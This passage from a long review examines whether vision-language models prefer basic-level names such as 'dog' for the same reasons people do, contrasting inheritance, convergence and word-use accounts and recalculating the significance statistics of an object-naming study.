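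An experiment with image classifiers comes closer to removing language altogether. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied 19 classifiers that had learned to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 numbered classes without any text. For each word, they found the direction in a language model's internal vectors that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each classifier's classes. Using nearly 600 class names, they fitted a rotation that maps the language model's directions onto the classifier's, then tested it on 120 other classes. Adding the rotated direction for an object to a classifier's vectors raised the classifier's relative odds of reporting that object about twentyfold.

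The match was only partial. In log odds, the effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction, and sibling categories in WordNet shared about two-thirds of it. More importantly, the result isn't evidence of convergence without human categories, because people had chosen the 1,000 classes the classifiers learned and sorted the training pictures into them. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and its successor, which learn without labels, and found less agreement on this measure than for comparison networks with randomized layers. The two label-free models did agree with language models in their ordinary vectors, so they share some structure with them.

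Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share structure but reject the conclusion that it is the structure of reality. They review evidence that includes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched ten groups of pictures to ten category names using only the relations within each set, with no paired examples. Their program classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, which would be hard to explain if text and pictures had no structure in common. Ramidi and Scharp point out that this structure could come from the learning algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the environment on Earth, where people collect all the data. The convergence view of categories could still hold if the structure came from the environment, since people and models would be learning from the same one.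 It would be harder to defend if the structure came from human brains, because models would then be learning it from people.

### Names as an efficient code

Rosch also wrote that the task of a category system is to provide the most information for the least effort. Information theory offers an exact version of this idea, the information bottleneck. A speaker has a meaning M in mind and chooses a word W, and a listener uses the word to work out which features U the speaker is thinking of. A system of names is efficient if it minimizes

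I(M; W) − β I(W; U).

The first term is complexity, the amount of information the words encode about the meaning. The second is accuracy, the amount they give the listener about the features. β sets how heavily accuracy is weighted against complexity. In the toy world, complexity is 1 bit with names for the two superordinate categories, 2 bits with names for the four basic categories, and 3 bits with names for the eight items. More names allow greater accuracy but increase complexity.

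*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applied this to the names of 330 color samples in American English and 110 languages of non-industrialized societies. All the languages came close to the best accuracy possible for their complexity. A follow-up, *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019), found the same for Dutch and French names for 192 household containers. Each language was more efficient than all 10,000 scrambled versions of its naming system. For animals, the researchers derived efficient categories from 757 features. As complexity increased, fish separated first, then insects and worms, and then birds from mammals. This only partly matches the order in which languages seem to add such words. They tend to add a word for insects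 and worms after one for birds, and the derived sequence had no category for snakes.

These findings suggest that languages have similar categories partly because their speakers face the same problem. They don't identify a single best level, since a different β gives a different number of categories. The measurements also came from people, since Dutch speakers had judged which containers were alike and listed the animals' features.

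Efficiency also isn't enough to make categories human-like. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated random color-naming systems and found that 38% were quite unlike any in the survey of 110 languages. As a group, these were more efficient than the human systems. They then trained pairs of small neural networks to communicate about colors. One network named a color, and the other guessed the color from the name. Each new pair learned from examples of the previous pair's names, and the first pair started with random names. After up to 250 generations, the names were efficient and closer to human systems than the random ones were. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

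This is good evidence that human-like categories can arise without human words, at least for colors. The networks did receive some human information, because the researchers used a color space modeled on human vision and used estimates from human naming data to set how often each color appeared. VLMs also learn names that people have already settled on instead of developing their own, so the experiment is better evidence about why languages have the categories they do than about why a VLM has them.

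### The influence of captions on images and features

Defenders of the inheritance view can reply that a model learns from a dataset rather than directly from the world, and that human captions help determine what the dataset contains. CLIP learned only from images that came with text, so anything that people rarely photograph and describe was rare in its training data. P(c) in the formula for category utility is then the category's share of captioned pictures, which may be very different from its share of things in the world.

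CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, so its training gives little weight to visual features that captions never reflect. In the toy world, removing two of the three features of each basic category was enough to give the superordinate level the highest utility. If captions have a similar influence on a real encoder, the level with the highest utility could depend on what people mention in them. An encoder trained without captions avoids this influence, but people still choose its training pictures. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds are possible.

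Defenders of the convergence view can reasonably reply that people who photograph birds decide how many birds are in the training data, but they don't cause feathers to occur with wings, and a network can learn this pattern from the pictures alone. This reply works well for groups such as birds, whose members share many visible features. It is weaker for furniture, whose members share few, and for the preference for "dog" over "spaniel", which depends on how many features count at each level and how often each kind of dog appears.

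## The view that models copy word use and not categories

On the word-use view, a VLM's answer of "dog" is evidence only that it has learned the word. Supporters can accept the weakest version of the inheritance claim, that models get names from captions, but they deny that a model's use of those names shows that it groups things as humans do.

### From caption frequencies to a preference for "dog"

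Take the earlier example of 100 spaniel captions, but with 80 that say "dog", 15 that say "spaniel" and 5 that say "animal". How often a model that fits them perfectly answers "dog" depends on the temperature T, a number that the person running the model can set after training. The model produces the word w with probability

p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T), summed over all words v.

If T is 1, the model reproduces the captioners' proportions. If T is 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling, and the share of "dog" rises to 96%. As T approaches 0, that share approaches 100%.

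The model now prefers the basic level more strongly than the people who wrote the captions, and the difference comes entirely from T. A model can exaggerate even a narrow majority. If 51 captioners wrote "dog" and 49 wrote "spaniel", a model that picks the most likely word would always say "dog". If two of the 51 switched, it would always say "spaniel". If most captioners write "penguin" for a penguin, the model will say "penguin", so word frequencies could also explain why models make the same exception for atypical birds as people do.

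Real naming data are messier than this example. *Object Naming in Language and Vision* introduces ManyNames, a dataset with names from 36 people for each of 25,000 objects in photographs. People mostly agreed, but more than 90% of the objects received at least two different names. The proportions also depend on the photograph. *What makes a duck a duck?* describes two pictures of ducks from this dataset. For the first, more people said "bird" than "duck", and for the second, more said "duck". A model that reproduced these proportions would need to pick up whatever in the second picture makes people say "duck". Even if it only copied word use, it would therefore need considerable visual knowledge, though this could consist of many associations between visual details and words.

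Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, tested whether three VLMs from 2023 reproduce the proportions in which people use different names for an object. They collected ten names from each model for each of 2,100 ManyNames objects and compared them with the names people had given. The best model, a version of LLaVA, scored about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions.

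The researchers used a temperature of 0.5 and left out the least likely words. With those settings, even a perfect model of the spaniel captions would output "dog" every time. But that model would still score well above 0.5 on the spaniel pictures, and Testoni and colleagues report that other settings made no significant difference overall. So these models did not closely copy human naming proportions. This is evidence against the simplest form of the word-use view, at least for models of that period, but it doesn't show that the models relied on categories instead. They may have copied word use imperfectly, or learned from captions with different proportions.

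An instruction to answer as an expert could also change a model's answer through word frequencies. Suppose that 10 of the 100 spaniel captions come from dog-show websites, and that 8 of these contain "spaniel" and 2 contain "dog". The other 90 must then contain "dog" 78 times, "spaniel" 7 times and "animal" 5 times. A model that has learned which words go with which kind of writing will answer "dog" by default. If the instruction makes it continue as a dog-show website would, the probability of "spaniel" rises from 15% to 80%, and it answers "spaniel".

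The model has not become any better at telling breeds apart, although this looks like the expert shift. In a VLM built like LLaVA, the image encoder produces the same vectors under both instructions. The bird experts Tanaka and Taylor tested, by contrast, had learned to recognize species quickly.

### People who name differently but sort alike

The word-use view is more plausible because people don't always group objects the way they name them. The best-known evidence is the container study mentioned earlier, *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), by Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues. They showed photographs of 60 common containers to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The most common names divided the containers into 7 categories in English, 15 in Spanish and 5 in Chinese. One Chinese word, *ping*, covered 40 of the 60, including objects that English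 speakers divided among "bottle", "jar" and "container". However, the three groups largely agreed when they sorted the same photographs by similarity.

A bilingual person can have two naming systems. Zaslavsky and colleagues analyzed Dutch and French container names, including a set from 30 bilinguals who named every container once in each language. French speakers distinguish a *flacon* from a *bouteille*, while Dutch speakers don't divide these containers in the same way. The bilinguals' two systems were more alike than those of monolingual Dutch and French speakers, so the two systems influence each other.

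Names are still related to similarity, though. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived their efficient naming systems from Dutch speakers' judgments of similarity, and assumed that French speakers would judge similarity in much the same way. They then measured how far real naming systems differed from the efficient ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, the systems of Dutch-only and French-only speakers both scored 0.11, while scrambled versions averaged 0.59 for Dutch and 0.56 for French. Speakers of different languages apparently see roughly the same similarities but group containers under names differently, and they seldom use one word for containers that have little in common.

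Names are therefore fairly good evidence that a speaker sees certain things as related, but poor evidence of where the speaker would draw boundaries between them without words. Containers may also be an extreme case, because people design them in many intermediate shapes. Few animals fall between dogs and cats, so there is less room for the meaning of "dog" to vary between languages.

People can also share a word without sharing the concept. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed the others meant the same thing. A model's use of "penguin" is therefore weak evidence that its concept matches any one person's.

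### What word statistics leave out

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, make the most detailed case that patterns among words don't amount to human word meanings. On their account, a word points to a concept, and the concept holds much of what a person knows about the thing. In one example, Marjorie can't stay for a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener understands that somebody has to feed Fred and let him out, although she mentions neither.

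They list five things that word meanings should support: describing a scene, choosing words to suit one's goals, following instructions, understanding new combinations such as "apartment dog", and changing one's beliefs after being told something. They accept that language models capture similarity between words fairly well, but argue that similarity is not enough for any of the five. Psychologists in the 1970s mapped mammals by how similar people judged them to be, and distances on the map helped predict how quickly people could classify the animals. The map's two main dimensions seemed to be size and how predatory the animal is, and nobody could recognize a sheep from those. By this standard, a model could match human similarity judgments perfectly and still lack the concept of a sheep.

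Lake and Murphy tested whether language models classify things consistently. They gave two early models, BERT and GPT-2, sentences such as "A squirrel is a ___" and "Squirrels are ___" for 31 animals, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to bird, insect, mammal and fish.

| | Correct, singular | Correct, plural | Different answers to the two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.8% | 77.4% | 51.6% |
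| GPT-2 | 83.9% | 77.4% | 35.5% |

BERT classifies squirrels as mammals when the word is plural but as birds when it is singular. This inconsistency is more informative than the wrong answer itself, because a person who wrongly believes that whales are fish will give that answer in both the singular and the plural, while a system that relies on patterns of wording may not.

They also tested an image-captioning system that described ordinary pictures of suitcases well, but it described a car with its hood open as having a suitcase on top. An object recognizer identified ordinary umbrellas perfectly. When it had to rank 1,000 labels for photographs of animals sheltering under leaves or flowers, its median rank for "umbrella" was 181. Such systems seemed to have learned what umbrellas look like but not what they are for. By contrast, children who learn a name for a new kind of tool won't use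 that name for a similar object that lacks a part the tool needs to work.

These tests were informal, and the systems tested were far weaker than the VLMs of 2026, so their failures don't show what current models can do. Lake and Murphy acknowledge that past predictions about what computers could never do have a "spotty" record. Their argument about evidence has held up better. If a model was trained on thousands of captioned pictures of umbrellas, its ability to name another umbrella reveals little about what else it has learned about them.

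### Why predicting words may require categories

One reply is that predicting words requires more than the word-use view assumes. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. A postage stamp is a stamp because of its connection to payment, letters and delivery, and it would still be one if it were made of glass or larger than a house. A model can learn those connections from text.

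Piantadosi and Hill also argue, much as Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten do, that a network could recover human concepts from the text that those concepts produced, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They leave open whether this happens, and say researchers can find out only by examining how a model's internal states relate to one another. If they are right, a model that learned by predicting words may have learned about more than words.

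For categories, the argument might go like this. A model that only had to caption spaniels could manage with the three proportions in the example, but the same language backbone also has to predict what comes after "the spaniel wagged its" and "the vet gave the terrier". Suppose there are 200 breeds and 50 facts that hold for nearly all of them. Storing each fact separately for each breed takes 10,000 entries. Storing that each breed is a dog and that each fact applies to dogs takes 250. A network with limited capacity would therefore predict better with something that works like a category. The benefit would be greatest at a level where members share many facts, which is close to the reasoning behind category utility.

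The pressure may be weak, however, because large networks can memorize a great deal. Good prediction also doesn't show what kind of category a model forms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that theories of conceptual role traditionally require not only similar patterns of relations but also sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Piantadosi and Hill cite much evidence of similarity, which Lake and Murphy would accept without conceding the main point. But Piantadosi and Hill also cite success at tasks such as answering factual questions, and they agree with Lake and Murphy that the models of the time needed to get better at inference and at combining concepts.

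Another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that models inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because others have passed the name on. This may explain how a model's word "dog" can be about dogs, but it doesn't show that the model has the human category. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly because experts in the community can tell them apart. On the word-use view, models are in a similar position, able to use a word without being able to sort the things it refers to.

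To find out which view is right, researchers need tests in which the most common name doesn't give the answer. Lupyan describes naming as only one use of categories; people also use them to infer things they can't observe. A husky looks more like a wolf than like a chihuahua. Suppose researchers told a model that the husky in one picture has an invented trait, and asked which animals in other pictures are likely to have it too. If the model chose the chihuahua over the wolf however they worded the question, this would favor the view that it has a category of dogs. If it chose by appearance alone, or changed its answer with the wording, the result would favor the word-use view.

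A supporter of the word-use view could object that the model might name each animal internally and then follow the usual wording of sentences about dogs. Rewriting only the captions, rather than all the text as in the earlier test of inheritance, would help settle this. If the model switched to "spaniel" but still extended new traits from spaniels to other dogs, its category of dogs wouldn't depend on the name it prefers. The word-use view would then be right about why models say "dog" but wrong that they have no category of dogs.

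## Do the object-naming experiments show a human basic level?

The inheritance, convergence and word-use views are all possible explanations of why VLMs prefer basic-level names. The evidence for this preference comes from a few experiments in which models named pictures, and the results depend a good deal on how the researchers scored the answers.

### Naming 28,250 pictures

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore took their pictures from Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories, such as acorn, antelope, airplane and anchor. Its makers chose the categories by how often people use their names, then dropped those that human raters found too abstract. Sawyer and colleagues randomly selected 50 images from each category, or 28,250 in all. They showed these to Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct, a model from Meta with 11 billion parameters, and Molmo 7B-D, a smaller model from the Allen Institute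 for AI.

Both models received the instruction "Describe the main subject in this image in minimal words", with each answer limited to 30 tokens. An answer counted as basic-level if it contained Ecoset's word for the category, so "An airplane on a runway" counted for a picture in the airplane category. Any other answer counted as not basic-level.

When the prompt didn't ask for few words, the models often wrote long descriptions. One introduced an "Air Canada passenger plane" and then called it "the plane" twice. Sawyer and colleagues saw no clear preference for the basic level in answers like this, so their result applies to short answers. English basic-level names tend to be shorter than subordinate ones, so a preference for brevity could also lead a model to write "plane".

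In a second run, the researchers used the same pictures with an expert prompt. They told the model to name the type of expert on the main object, say that it was one, and then describe the main subject in minimal words. For one picture, a model called itself a "Marinier" and described a black anchor with a yellow rope.

The table gives the share of answers that contained the category word:

| Pictures and prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
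|---|---|---|
| All, plain prompt | 60% | 52% |
| All, expert prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Biological, plain prompt | 64% | 55% |
| Non-biological, plain prompt | 58% | 51% |
| Biological, expert prompt | 61% | 49.4% |
| Non-biological, expert prompt | 51% | 49.1% |

Sawyer and colleagues concluded that the models prefer the basic level, that they use it less for non-biological things, as people do, and that they use it less when acting as experts, as human experts do.

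### What a word match counts

A word match is a rough guide to the level of a name. It misses synonyms, so "a plane on a runway" could count as a failure for a picture in the airplane category. It also counts a wrong answer as a name at another level. Sawyer and colleagues describe all 12,870 of Llama's unmatched answers in the expert run as subordinate or superordinate, although some were probably synonyms and others mistakes.

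Faulty labels are a smaller problem. The researchers found one picture labeled "banana" that showed a child in front of what seemed to be a banana tree. They then checked 530 pictures and found no other clear errors, so the true error rate is probably below 1%, far too low to explain why 40% of Llama's answers lacked the category word. But a correct label may not name what a viewer would call the main subject. If a photograph labeled "anchor" shows the anchor on the deck of a ship, "a ship" is a reasonable answer.

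Word matching also counts some narrower names as basic-level. It accepts "sports car" because the name contains "car", and "chestnut-collared swift", a bird species, because the name contains "swift". It can't distinguish these from "black anchor", which is a basic-level name with a description added.

These errors can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. The table shows 100 answers from each of two imaginary models:

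| Type of answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic-level name that matches the label | 60 | 35 |
| Narrower name that contains the label, such as "sports car" | 0 | 25 |
| Synonym of the basic-level name | 20 | 0 |
| Narrower name without the label, such as "spaniel" | 5 | 30 |
| Wider name, such as "animal" | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong object | 10 | 10 |

Both models score 60% on the word match, but Model A uses basic-level names 80% of the time, while Model B uses them 35% of the time and narrower names 55% of the time. Llama's 60% could come from either pattern.

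Other researchers' scoring methods separate some of these cases. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) tests 13 models on 10 sets of pictures and distinguishes answers that are too general from answers that are wrong. Models made both kinds of error, and tailored prompts reduced them, which suggests that a model can sometimes produce a more specific name than the one it first gives. *Taxonomy Aware Evaluation of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a method that places a model's answer in a hierarchy of categories and measures how close it is to the correct label, so "bird" gets partial credit for a picture of a robin. Either method would show much more than word matching does about which level of name a model tends to use.

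Even ordinary tests of accuracy are sensitive to such choices. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) traces conflicting results on these models' classification accuracy to differences in method. When models could answer in their own words, they did worse than in other tests only because researchers had matched the answers poorly to the official labels. The paper also provides new labels for 625 ImageNet classes, allowing more than one correct label per picture. Ecoset has only one label per picture, so a model gets no credit for naming another object that is plainly there.

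To recognize subordinate names, a scorer also needs to know which ones people use. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues collected such names from Italian speakers for 187 concrete words, such as kinds of bear for "bear". They used these lists to test language and vision models rather than to score names for pictures, but similar lists in English would let a scorer count subordinate names directly.

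### The choice of categories and the 50% baseline

Ecoset's words may not be basic-level for people. Its makers chose them largely by frequency, which is an unreliable guide because the superordinate word is often more common than the basic-level one. Nobody tested the 565 categories on speed, shape or shared attributes, the measures that originally identified the basic level.

Choosing categories by frequency also makes it harder to tell why a model matches Ecoset's labels. A model that generally favors common words would match many of them even if it had no preference for any level of a hierarchy. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that using word frequency may have affected their results and suggest repeating the work with basic categories chosen in other ways.

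The researchers judged the models against a baseline of 50%, reasoning that people use the basic level most often, so a model that shares it should use it at least half the time. But a level can be the most common of three with just over a third of the answers. Alongside their main results, the researchers also compare the models with random selection among the three levels, which would put the baseline at 33%.

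Neither figure fits the scoring method. Both assume that every answer is a correct name at one of the three levels, but real answers include synonyms and mistakes. A model choosing words at random from an English vocabulary would almost never write "anteater" for a picture of an anteater, so chance matches are close to 0%. Molmo's 52% is far above that. It shows that Molmo recognizes many objects and often uses the same words as Ecoset's makers, but not which level Molmo tends to use when it can produce several correct names.

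To show a human basic level, researchers need to know which names the model could have given. Rosch and colleagues checked this for their students, but Sawyer and colleagues did not check it for the models. If Molmo can't tell a spaniel from a terrier, "dog" is the most specific correct name it can give. In a follow-up, researchers could ask the model for the breed in each picture, then include only the pictures where it answered correctly.

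The experiment also had no human participants, so there is no direct evidence that people would name these pictures as the models did. Llama's 60% is hard to compare with the nearly 99% for Rosch's students, because the students named a small set of pictures and the researchers judged the level of each name, accepting more than one exact word. People might also score well below 99% on Ecoset if a program looked for a single word in their answers, since people seldom all chose the same name for an object in ManyNames.

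*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed well with people about the most typical colors but differed considerably on a wider set. Across the models, 21 color terms were common, compared with the 11 basic categories found in studies of people. Some models used only core terms, while others made finer distinctions with words for lightness. The models also gave identical colors different names on different objects. A test of only typical colors would have shown close agreement with people, and average scores over Ecoset could similarly hide categories that models and people name differently.

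### Biological and non-biological things

Llama's answers contained the category word for 64% of biological pictures and 58% of non-biological ones, and Molmo's gap was slightly smaller. Sawyer and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people are more likely to use subordinate names for non-biological things than for biological ones.

They concede that this human difference is hard to quantify. Rosch's students wrote hardly any subordinate names, so the difference in that task can't have been large. Those results give no reason to predict a gap of five or six percentage points.

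The scoring also makes the lower score for non-biological things hard to interpret. Subordinate names for artifacts often contain the basic-level name, as "kitchen chair", "hand saw" and "passenger plane" do, whereas "spaniel" and "robin" don't contain "dog" and "bird". Even if models used more subordinate names for artifacts, many would still count as matches. The lower score may therefore come from something else, such as synonyms ("sofa" for "couch"), crowded scenes or objects the models failed to recognize. The published totals don't distinguish between these causes.

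### Recalculating the statistics

Sawyer and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two rates with the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If x₁ of n₁ answers match in one group and x₂ of n₂ in the other, then

z = (x₁/n₁ − x₂/n₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ],

where p is the share of matches in both groups together. By the usual convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and the cutoff for the 1% level is 2.58.

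The reported z values do not follow from the reported counts. For Llama, 17,030 of 28,250 answers matched with the plain prompt and 15,380 of 28,250 with the expert prompt. The rates differ by 0.0584 with a standard error of 0.00416, so z is about 14, not the reported 77.

The biological comparison has an additional problem. Sawyer and colleagues give the numbers of biological and non-biological categories as 204 and 361, but their percentages fit 202 and 363. The table therefore shows the result for both splits where it matters:

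| Comparison | Reported z | Recalculated z |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain against expert prompt | 77 | 14.0 |
| Molmo, plain against expert prompt | 17 | 7.3 |
| Llama, biological against non-biological, plain prompt | 38 | 7.0 to 8.5 |
| Molmo, the same | 30 | 4.4 to 5.7 |
| Llama, biological against non-biological, expert prompt | 50 | 14.1 to 15.5 |
| Molmo, the same | 9 | −0.7 to 0.5 |

Most of the corrected values would still be highly significant if the test were suitable. The exception is Molmo under the expert prompt, where the reported z is 9 (p < 0.01) but there is no significant difference in the counts. With 204 biological categories, the difference reverses, to 48.9% for biological things and 49.4% for the rest.

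### Why 50 pictures of one category are not 50 independent tests

The z-test assumes that each picture is an independent trial, but pictures from the same category are not, because a model that writes "plane" for one airplane will probably write it for many others. The experiment could then record dozens of failures that all come from the same word choice.

Statisticians allow for this with a quantity called the design effect. If each category has m pictures, and the results for two pictures in the same category have correlation ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

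1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 pictures per category and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 28,250 pictures then carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Since z depends on the square root of the variance, it shrinks by a factor of about 4.

The z-score for Llama's biological difference falls from 8.5 to about 2.1, which barely passes the 5% significance threshold. If the split is 204 and 361, as given in the study's text, it falls from 7.0 to about 1.8 and is no longer significant. Molmo's z-scores fall to between 1.1 and 1.4.

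The value of 0.3 is only illustrative, but it is plausible. It would mean that the match rates of individual categories typically differ from Llama's average of 60% by about 27 percentage points. That could easily happen if the models nearly always wrote "car" for cars but usually wrote a non-matching word for another category. With a correlation of only 0.1, Llama's z would still be between 2.9 and 3.5. Anyone with the results for each category could calculate the actual correlation.

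This correction is needed because Sawyer and colleagues draw conclusions about biological and non-biological things in general, not just about how Llama names things in these 565 categories. For that purpose, the categories are the sample, and only about 200 of them are biological. The evidence for a general difference is weak in Llama and weaker in Molmo.

### What the expert prompt changed

Comparing the prompts requires a different test from the standard z-test, which assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. Both runs used the same pictures, and a picture of an anchor that is easy to name under one prompt is probably easy to name under the other.

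A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the pictures for which the result changed. If b pictures matched only with the plain prompt and c matched only with the expert prompt, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

For Llama, b − c is 17,030 − 15,380 = 1,650. The study doesn't report b and c separately, but the totals limit z to a range. It would be about 41 if the expert prompt only removed matches, and about 11 if it removed and added as many as the totals allow. The reported 77 is therefore impossible in a paired test as well. For Molmo, z must be between about 5 and 29.

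Pictures in the same category may also change together, so it is safer to calculate one change per category and test the average of those 565 changes. Llama lost an average of 2.9 matches out of 50 per category, and Molmo lost 1.5. If the changes had a standard deviation of 10 pictures, these averages would be about 6.9 and 3.6 standard errors from zero. The expert prompt therefore very probably reduced the number of matches, even though the reported statistics are wrong.

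It is much less clear what the models said in place of the category word. Tanaka and Taylor counted the subordinate names their experts used, but Sawyer and colleagues measured only how often the category word disappeared. The models may have used more subordinate names, but more synonyms, broader names or mistakes would have produced the same result.

The 30-token limit on answers could also explain the fall. The expert prompt required the model to name a profession and claim to belong to it before describing the picture, and the researchers note that this often used up some of the tokens. If the limit cut off about one in ten of the Llama answers that would otherwise have matched, that would explain the entire fall. The researchers could test this by allowing longer answers or by scoring only the final description. Scoring only the description would also fix an error in the opposite direction,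 since a model that calls itself a "dog trainer" has already used the word "dog" before it describes anything.

The fall also followed a different pattern in each model. Llama's match rate fell by about 3 percentage points for biological things and 7 for non-biological ones, while Molmo's fell by about 5 and 2. These opposite patterns would have no obvious explanation if the prompt simply made models name things as human experts do. Sawyer and colleagues call the results contradictory.

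Accuracy could help separate a real expert shift from a general decline, since people who become experts also get better at recognizing things in their field. A 2025 thesis extending the work of Sawyer and colleagues added tests of how models answer questions about pictures. With the plain prompt, the models were more accurate when they used the basic level. The expert prompt moved them away from the basic level but did not make them more accurate. If the expert prompt made the models even slightly worse at identifying objects, some of the apparent expert shift would be wrong names.

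Text-only tests make this more plausible. A technical report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that telling a model to be an expert did not improve its accuracy on difficult factual questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. According to Digital Today's *"You are an expert" prompts can backfire and lower AI accuracy*, a team led by Hu found that such prompts lowered overall scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier text-only relative of Llama 3.2 Vision. The prompts sometimes improved writing and reasoning in conversation but made answers worse in coding, mathematics and the humanities. These tasks differ greatly from naming an anchor, but the results show that an expert prompt can change how a model writes without making it more knowledgeable.

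### Dog experts and bird experts

Sawyer and colleagues' work had at least one close precedent, though they wrote that they could find no earlier work on the basic level in language models or VLMs. Leong and Lake, in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* (2024), tested LLaVA and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They had the models name objects in pictures and gave the expert role in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request.

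When told to act as an expert, GPT-4V used more subordinate names in the expert's own domain, as people do, but LLaVA did not. LLaVA may have learned too few specific names, since the object labels used to create its instruction data included no dog breeds or bird species. It may also have been less responsive to role instructions. To show an expert shift, a model must both know the experts' words and change its word choice when told to.

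Leong and Lake compared expert roles in different domains, as Tanaka and Taylor had compared human experts. This is considerably better than telling a model to be an expert on whatever is in the picture, because if any expert role made answers longer or less accurate, the effect should appear for both dogs and birds. A shift toward species names for birds alone is harder to explain as a general effect of playing an expert.

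GPT-4V also used more basic-level names for dogs when it acted as a bird expert than when it had no role, which Leong and Lake had not predicted. They concluded that GPT-4V behaves by default like someone with moderate expertise rather than a novice, and that a prompt can raise or lower that level.

Human expertise differs from this, because people who take up birdwatching normally still know the names of dog breeds, even while they are talking about birds. The system prompt did not change GPT-4V's parameters, so any breed names the model could produce by default were still stored in it when it answered "dog". It was apparently imitating what a bird expert would say, including how little such a person might know about dogs. The caption-frequency account can explain this fairly easily if people who write about birds mostly call dogs "dogs".

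The upward shift also makes the default condition essential. Suppose that a model names the breed of 40% of dogs by default, 40% as a dog expert and 25% as a bird expert. The dog-expert role has no effect, and the bird-expert role lowers the use of breed names by 15 percentage points. A researcher who compared only the two experts could wrongly conclude that expertise about dogs raises it by 15 points. Researchers can easily test the same model with and without an expert role, whereas Tanaka and Taylor could not test the same people with and without their expertise.

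The two experiments support the claim that some VLMs often use common, mid-level words in short answers, and that a change of role can alter their choice. The evidence that an expert role leads to more subordinate names is better for GPT-4V than for Llama or Molmo, because Leong and Lake tested for that shift in a particular domain. Neither experiment establishes that the models' basic level matches that of people looking at the same pictures.

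The models are also old. GPT-4V and the first versions of LLaVA date from 2023, and Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo from 2024. Neither experiment appears to have a published replication on the far more capable models of 2026. If a stronger model reliably identifies a cocker spaniel when asked for the breed but still answers "dog" when asked what is in the picture, researchers can rule out an inability to recognize the breed as the reason.

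## Does category knowledge come from the text or the images?

Researchers can't easily tell whether a finished model learned a category from text or from images. They can find out more by building the model themselves and controlling what each part learns. Xu and colleagues have come closest to a causal test of this kind. They joined an encoder trained only on images to a language model trained only on text, and chose which category names would accompany the pictures. They showed that VLMs can recognize birds without training on any picture labeled "bird".

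### Learning "crow" without "bird"

Xu and colleagues used DINOv2 as the encoder and Qwen3, an openly available language model from Alibaba, as the backbone. They mainly used the Qwen3 versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They froze the encoder and backbone and trained only the projector between them, so the encoder could not learn from words, or the backbone from pictures.

The experiment used 17,336 photographs of single objects from a collection called THINGS. The photographs cover 1,216 narrow categories, such as crow, koala and kayak, which belong to 53 broader categories, or hypernyms, such as bird, mammal and vehicle. The VLM learned to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In some versions of the training, it also learned from questions about hypernyms.

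The researchers removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the links between narrow categories and hypernyms, along with the questions that depended on those links. A model might then learn that pictures of crows show birds, but get no question about whether pictures of parrots do. In a separate series, they removed whole hypernyms. With 100% removed, the two methods give the same training set, in which the model learned to recognize crows, parrots and cardinals, but no picture came with the word "bird" or any other hypernym.

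The test used new pictures and was scored with macro F1. The F1 score for "yes" combines how often the model's "yes" answers are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "no", here on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing can produce a fairly high score. In the test with no hypernym labels, the right answer was "yes" for 332 questions about mammals and "no" for 149. Always answering "yes" to these would score about 41, and flipping a coin would score about 48.

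The VLMs recognized hypernyms at above-chance rates at every level of label removal, even when all hypernym labels were removed. In a larger version of the experiment that used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the VLM scored 78.4 without any hypernym labels.

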